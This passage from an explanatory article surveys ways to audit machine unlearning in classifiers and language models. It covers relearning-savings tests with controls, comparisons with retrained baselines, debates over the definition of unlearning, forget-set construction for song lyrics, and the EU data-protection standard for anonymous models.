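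Removing the selected features from the original model cut its accuracy on the forgotten class by 83 to 99 percentage points and left its accuracy on the other classes almost unchanged, so the features matter for that class. Amplifying unrelated features by the same amount would be a useful further control.

Low scores are ambiguous too. Steering lowered Bad-T's accuracy on birds, which looks more like damage than deletion. EU-K resets and retrains some layers. If those layers come after the steered one, EU-K's score of zero may mean only that the retrained layers cannot use the old features, which the earlier layers might still compute.

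### Measuring how fast a model relearns

Relearning is the test closest to one from psychology. Like Ebbinghaus with his syllables, the auditor measures savings, but compares two models instead of two sessions with the same person. Suppose a model that never saw the forgotten facts needs 200 training examples to reach 90% accuracy on questions about them, and the unlearned model needs 20:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{200 - 20}{200} = 90\%$$

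The unlearned model might simply be a faster learner. To rule this out, the auditor also teaches both models new facts of equal difficulty that neither has seen:

| Model | Examples needed for the forgotten facts | Examples needed for new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the forgotten facts | 200 | 200 |
| Unlearned model, possibility A | 20 | 200 |
| Unlearned model, possibility B | 20 | 20 |

In possibility A, something specific to the forgotten facts has survived. In possibility B, the model learns everything quickly, so the 90% is not evidence of a trace.

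The model might also have learned the answers from the relearning examples. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) controls for this by retraining on some of the forgotten material and testing on the rest. It also compares methods at the same starting accuracy, since a model that rises from 30% to 60% gains more than one that rises from 50% to 60%, even though both end at the same accuracy.

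Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, ran a properly controlled relearning test on CIFAR-10 classifiers. They trained ten models from scratch without one class, then trained these and the unlearned models on five images from that class. They counted how many passes through those images (epochs) each model needed to recognize at least 90% of the class's test images.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Epochs | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
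|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

If 46 epochs is typical for the retrained models, savings were 24–46% for SSD and about 66% for POUR-D. Both also kept more of their accuracy on the other classes, so this is good evidence that something remained. SCRUB's savings were about 90%, but its accuracy on the other classes had fallen to zero. A classifier can recognize every bird by labeling every picture a bird, so the auditor has to check the other classes too.

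The Amnesiac model never relearned the class within the time allowed. Yet its hidden states for that class resembled those of the retrained models much less than the original model's did. It was therefore not equivalent to a model that had never seen the class, and its slow relearning may be due to damage. Passing this test shows that no remnant speeds up this kind of training, but a remnant might still speed up another kind.

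Relearning results mean little without a comparison model that was never trained on the material. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applies its relearning procedure to classifiers retrained without one of ten classes, and they reach 12% to 54% accuracy on the omitted class. Rupa and Andy found that secrets returned after one to three training steps in their small edited transformers, but they did not measure how many steps a network that had never learned the secrets would need.

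Results can also depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) reports relearning tests on image generators. After the same short relearning, every unlearned model produced fewer forgotten images than the retrained control when the images were handwritten digits, but more when they were faces.

An auditor can test a language model by training it further on text that doesn't contain the forgotten answers. *BLUR* (2025) reports that such training moved models' replies closer to their old answers for every dataset and method tested, even when the text had little to do with the forgotten subject. Nonsense text like "Lorem ipsum" had a slight effect. If a detailed answer returns this way, it was probably still stored, since the text couldn't have taught it. A small rise in word overlap is weaker evidence, because it might come from more fluent writing. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) adds the right control,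 which is to take a model retrained without the forgotten data, train it on the same harmless text, and check that the forgotten content does not appear.

### Comparing with a retrained model

The earlier tests all need a retrained model as a baseline, and the strongest test compares the unlearned model with that baseline directly. One retrained model is not enough, because training is partly random and each run produces a different model. Yong and colleagues measured this variation by comparing the hidden states of their ten retrained classifiers, using a similarity score that is 1 when two models arrange the same images in the same way.

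On images of the forgotten class, similarity between pairs of retrained models ranged from 0.78 to 0.84, while the original model's similarity to them averaged 0.58. SSD looked successful from its answers, with accuracy of zero on the forgotten class and 97% on the others, but its similarity to the retrained models was only 0.60. None of the seven unlearning methods fell within the retrained models' range on that class, while an eleventh retrained model did.

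Two models can give the same answers and still have different hidden states. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, the method whose accuracy was closest to that of retraining had the largest difference in features on the forget set. A model can also score within the normal range on every measure and still differ in ways those measures miss, so Yong and colleagues treat a score outside the range as evidence of a difference, but a score inside it only as a failure to find one.

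Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, object that many methods can't reliably reach this standard. Two models may have learned the same datasets in a different order and therefore have slightly different weights. For linear models, Yu and colleagues show that gradient ascent on the forget set changes the difference between the weights to

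$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t \Delta_0$$

after $t$ steps, where $M$ depends only on the forget set and the step size. If $M$ stretches some direction by 0.1, the difference along it grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, and by about 117 after 50 steps. The two models therefore move apart and can't both end up close to the same retrained model.

They saw similar divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters that had learned four datasets in different orders. Forgetting was usually slowest when the model had learned the forget set last. The argument covers only methods that use the forget set alone, not those that also train on the retain set. It shows that forget-set-only methods can't guarantee that every model will match its retrained counterpart, which is a reason to check each result against a retrained model rather than drop the comparison.

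### What deserves the name unlearning

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only when the result is approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained on data that excludes a precisely specified forget set. They would call other aims suppression, editing or alignment.

Their best example is a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to make the model unlearn it. The model could refuse every problem in that dataset and still keep the mathematical skill it gained from them. Testing it only on those problems would miss that skill, but comparing it on new problems with a model retrained without the dataset would reveal it.

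Yoon and colleagues answer several objections:

- **Users only need protection from the content.** They agree that this is often enough, but want developers to claim only that the model does not disclose it.
- **Nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model.** They accept a substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set, if developers explain what it approximates.
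- **A retrained model may still know the fact from other documents, or make up an answer.** They reply that this is what removing one dataset's influence should lead to. Silence on the subject is a different goal.

The reply about checkpoints runs into the same problem as the restoration study, since a checkpoint may already contain the knowledge from earlier data.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction but assigns the names the other way round. It uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behavior that the examples represent. Suppose a model learned to recognize circles from many pictures, and two of them are in the forget set. After successful untraining, the model will still recognize circles because the other pictures are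 enough to teach it, whereas successful unlearning will remove that ability.

The name matters less than the choice of comparison model. If a person wants their records removed, the right comparison is a model trained without those records. If the goal is to remove weapons knowledge, the right comparison is a model trained without any text that teaches it. A model retrained without only a few sample documents would be far too lenient a standard.

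### Choosing what to forget

All of this assumes that somebody knows which data to remove. A songwriter who wants a model to stop reciting a song can name the song, but not every document the model learned the words from. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched a training dataset for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Five-word sequences that also appeared in the dataset covered 94% of the song, and the matches came from at least 147 documents. Copies of the song turned up in places such as a program's source code and a restaurant review. Some songs also overlapped with older text, such as one that quotes a poem from 1910.

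Jha and colleagues built forget sets for 50 songs and books at a time by searching training data for matching text. They counted a passage as extractable if a model, given 100 characters, had at least a 0.1% chance of continuing with exactly the next 100. The same forget sets, averaged over three models, gave very different results:

| Unlearning method | Fewer extractable passages, requested works | Fewer extractable passages, other works |
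|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 10.5% | 18.7% |
| RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% |
| UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% |

Applying SimNPO to six models, using the text of the requested works directly, removed 99.4% of the extractable passages from those works, but also 86.3% of those from works nobody had asked to remove. An audit that checked only the requested works would count this as a success. Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one can miss the opposite problem, where too little is removed. If the forget set omits most copies of a song, a model retrained without that set can still recite the song, and so can an unlearned model that matches the retrained model perfectly.

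### What the law asks

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when they withdraw the consent on which its use depended. It does not mention trained models or retraining. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed models in its Opinion 28/2024. Under that opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining that data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant given the means someone is reasonably likely to use. This standard is close to deletion for a class of readers, and it does not require a match with a retrained model. Because it covers extraction from the model itself as well as through queries, varied questioning alone would not show that a model meets it.
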